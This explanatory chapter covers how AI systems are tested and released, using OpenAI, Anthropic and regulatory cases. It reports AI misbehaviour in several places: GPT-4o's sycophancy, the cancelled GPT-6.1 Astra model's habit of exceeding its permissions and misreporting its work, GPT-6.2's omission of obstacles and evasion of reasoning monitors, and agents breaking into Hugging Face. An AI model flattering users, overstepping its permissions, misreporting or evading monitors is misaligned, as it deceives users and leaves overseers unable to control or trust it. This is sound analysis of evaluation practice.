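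| Staff can undo wrong payments | Within a day | 20 out of 20 in a drill | Customers who get a wrong refusal may not complain |

The second claim fails. The assistant was right in all five runs on 480 requests, but on the other 120 it was right in only three runs out of five on average. That makes 2,400 + 360 = 2,760 correct runs out of 3,000, or 92%, and we couldn't have found the problem from that average alone.

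The third claim barely passes. The five runs of each request may all go the same way, so it is safer to count 600 tests than 3,000. By the rule of three, 600 tests without a failure imply a failure rate below 1 in 200. That figure applies to last month's customers, and people may be less honest once they hear that a machine approves refunds.

The manager could argue that 95% was too strict, but would need evidence, such as a trial in which clerks often contradicted themselves when given the same requests twice. Another option is to have the assistant decide each request three times before it acts, and send the request to a clerk unless all three decisions agree. Suppose the only choices are to pay or refuse, and the assistant has a 60% chance of being right each time it decides one of the 120 difficult requests. All three decisions would be right for 21.6% of these requests (0.6³) and wrong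 for 6.4% (0.4³). The clerk would get the other 72%, or about 86 of the 600 requests in total. If the clerk makes no mistakes, wrong decisions would fall from 8% of all requests to about 1.3%. This would be a new system, so the shop would have to test it on new requests.

### Releasing in stages

Even a system that meets all its thresholds may fail in ways nobody tested for. A *staged release* limits the damage by giving the new version to a small share of users first. If a service gets *N* requests a day, the new version handles a share *q* of them and fails on a share *f* of those, and the developer takes *t* days to notice and restore the old version, the number of failures is

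*N* × *q* × *f* × *t*.

If a system receives 10,000 requests a day and fails on 1% of them, and its developers take three days to react, a full release causes 300 failures, while a release limited to 5% of requests causes 15.

Rare failures take longer to appear when a release stage receives a smaller share of traffic. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 requests to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that affects one in 1,000. If a system receives 10,000 requests a day, a stage with 5% of the traffic takes six days to reach that number. Developers therefore increase the share step by step. Somebody also has to recognise the failure when it occurs, which is often the harder part.

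Going back to the old version (*rollback*) stops further failures but doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as paying money or deleting files. A developer who has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *sycophancy*.

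According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

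| Check before the release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it launched. It has since called this the wrong decision.

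Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's "Spec", its document on how models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. The failure was in checking, because nobody had turned that section into a test that could block a release.

The A/B test was poorly suited to filling that gap. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and this update had trained the model to earn them. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test of whether they are pleased. The two results shared a weakness, so they were less independent than they looked.

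It is less obvious that OpenAI should have cancelled the release because of the testers' doubts. None of the testers had explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If this happens with every second update, cancelling a release whenever a tester has doubts would block many good ones. Delaying the release by a few days would have been much less disruptive than cancelling it, and OpenAI could have used the time to find out what the testers were noticing and write a test for it.

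After the release, OpenAI watched early use for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the instructions that accompany each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It had previously used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

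### Sound weights on faulty servers

A chatbot's answers come from a whole system, and the model's weights are only one part of it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's servers and software that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the model itself was fine.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to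 the wrong kind of server.

A wrong setting caused the second fault, which began on 25 August. Some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and with certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround for a different problem had been hiding the fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had solved that problem. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether a debugging tool was on.

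Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers, and a first release to a small "canary" group) didn't catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final answer then counts the response as a success, even if the user sees a Thai word in the middle of it.

A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average score. Suppose a model solves 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks on a healthy server and 40% on a faulty one. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, the expected score falls by 0.32 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the standard error for 500 independent tasks is about 1.8 points. If 16% of requests went to a faulty server, the expected drop would be 6.4 points. That would be noticeable, but only if the benchmark ran through the same routing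 as customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the live service.

It has also developed tests that better distinguish a working set-up from a broken one. One possible approach is to send the same prompts to two servers and compare the probabilities they give to each token, which could reveal a fault even when both final answers are right.

Users noticed the problems before the tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and began to investigate only late in the month. Its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, which made the complaints harder to trace. The complaints were also contradictory, because most people were still getting normal answers.

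The rate of the first fault, misrouted requests, depended on the cloud provider. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Testing Sonnet 4 through one provider would therefore have been a poor guide to how it worked through another.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar problem occurred the following spring in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. Programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

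On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Those results may well have been accurate, but many customers preferred to wait for better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks. Better measurements of speed and intelligence wouldn't have shown which mattered more to customers.

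The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When someone returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money and time, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

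On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. When customers complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of the tests showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction four days after the release.

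Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release. Anthropic had already promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 faults, but the three changes described above still reached customers. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes one who appreciated the explanation but still didn't trust the company.

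### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Testing can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the Wall Street Journal's report didn't identify the evaluations.

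The model had improved in another respect, as it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between persistence and staying within permitted limits. An agent that never stops to ask permission may well complete more tasks, so a benchmark that counts only completed tasks could reward the behaviour that led OpenAI to cancel the release.

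OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time it cancelled the release because of bad test results, as it had promised to do. It was also under much more pressure, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so the cancellation is only weak evidence that its release process has improved. Nor can anyone check whether the decision was right. Users find out when a developer wrongly approves a system, but if the developer rejects it, the failures that the tests predicted never happen, whether or not the rejection was justified.

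Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November. OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with it. According to the card's overview, which TheZvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

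Jain gave two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, and one was how the model reports on its work. OpenAI may have judged the problem much milder in GPT-6.2, or the stronger safeguards around the model may have made up for it. OpenAI might also have accepted a result it would have rejected in September. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if OpenAI published its thresholds before testing.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, accuses it of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with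 four firms*. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which might have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI lacked a test it needed.

### What governments ask for

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that tests before release poorly predict how a system behaves in use. The GPT-4o and Claude failures fit that finding, but they are a biased sample, because companies write postmortems about releases that went wrong. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations showed that some prediction is possible, though not all of the forecasts were close.

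Official requirements cover the time after release as well as the tests before it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figures, so the appropriate level for a system that screens job applicants is open to argument. An ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

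These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The Australian government's technical standard for AI covers testing in its *Evaluate* part, which distinguishes informal from formal testing. In formal testing, an agency tests a fixed, numbered version of a system and uses the results to decide whether to deploy it. An agency that buys a system may have to install it in its own environment before formal testing, so that the test covers the system its staff will use. Because a small change to an AI system's data or settings can have large effects, the standard also calls for more thorough *regression testing*, which checks that what worked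 before still works. Systems that keep learning in use can change without a new version number, so agencies have to monitor them more closely.

The Singapore guidance is the most specific about testing whole systems. It says evaluators should reach the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memory, while keeping the tests isolated from live services. They should also check whether an agent did what it claims to have done. If a customer-service agent reports that it has paid a refund, the payment records should show one. Running such tests continuously could have caught Anthropic's misrouted requests, because the tests would have used the same routing as customers' messages. A single test before release would have missed them, because the routing changed later. The guidance therefore also recommends monitoring the system after release and reusing the earlier tests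 to do so.

None of these documents can make a test cover a failure nobody has thought of. The Australian and Singaporean texts do address the more ordinary problem of people releasing something different from what they tested.

### The dispute over assurance cases

Supporters of assurance cases say that writing out the argument exposes its weaknesses. For example, if OpenAI had listed the evidence that the GPT-4o update complied with each section of its behaviour document, it would have had none to list for sycophancy. Someone could still have approved the release, but they would have known that this evidence was missing.

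Critics answer that people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long made this objection and argues that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft supports her view. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, not long after its makers and the air force had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the danger because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the work as paperwork.

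The same could easily happen with AI. In April 2025, a team that wanted to launch could have written a neat argument for release from the A/B test results and listed the testers' unease as a minor objection. A safety case can also go out of date. One for Claude Sonnet 4 might have included the claim that requests went to the right servers, which was true until an engineer changed the routing.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. That seems the right lesson for AI as well. The list of objections is the most useful part, and people who gain nothing from the release should write it.

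In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described safety cases as something it was working towards, and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from there to the public.

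Researchers could test whether assurance cases help by collecting past releases with known outcomes, some good and some bad, and giving reviewers only the evidence that existed before each release. Half the reviewers would get that evidence as an assurance case and half as ordinary test reports, and all would say whether to release the system and what evidence was missing. If the critics are right, the reviewers with assurance cases would approve more of the bad releases.
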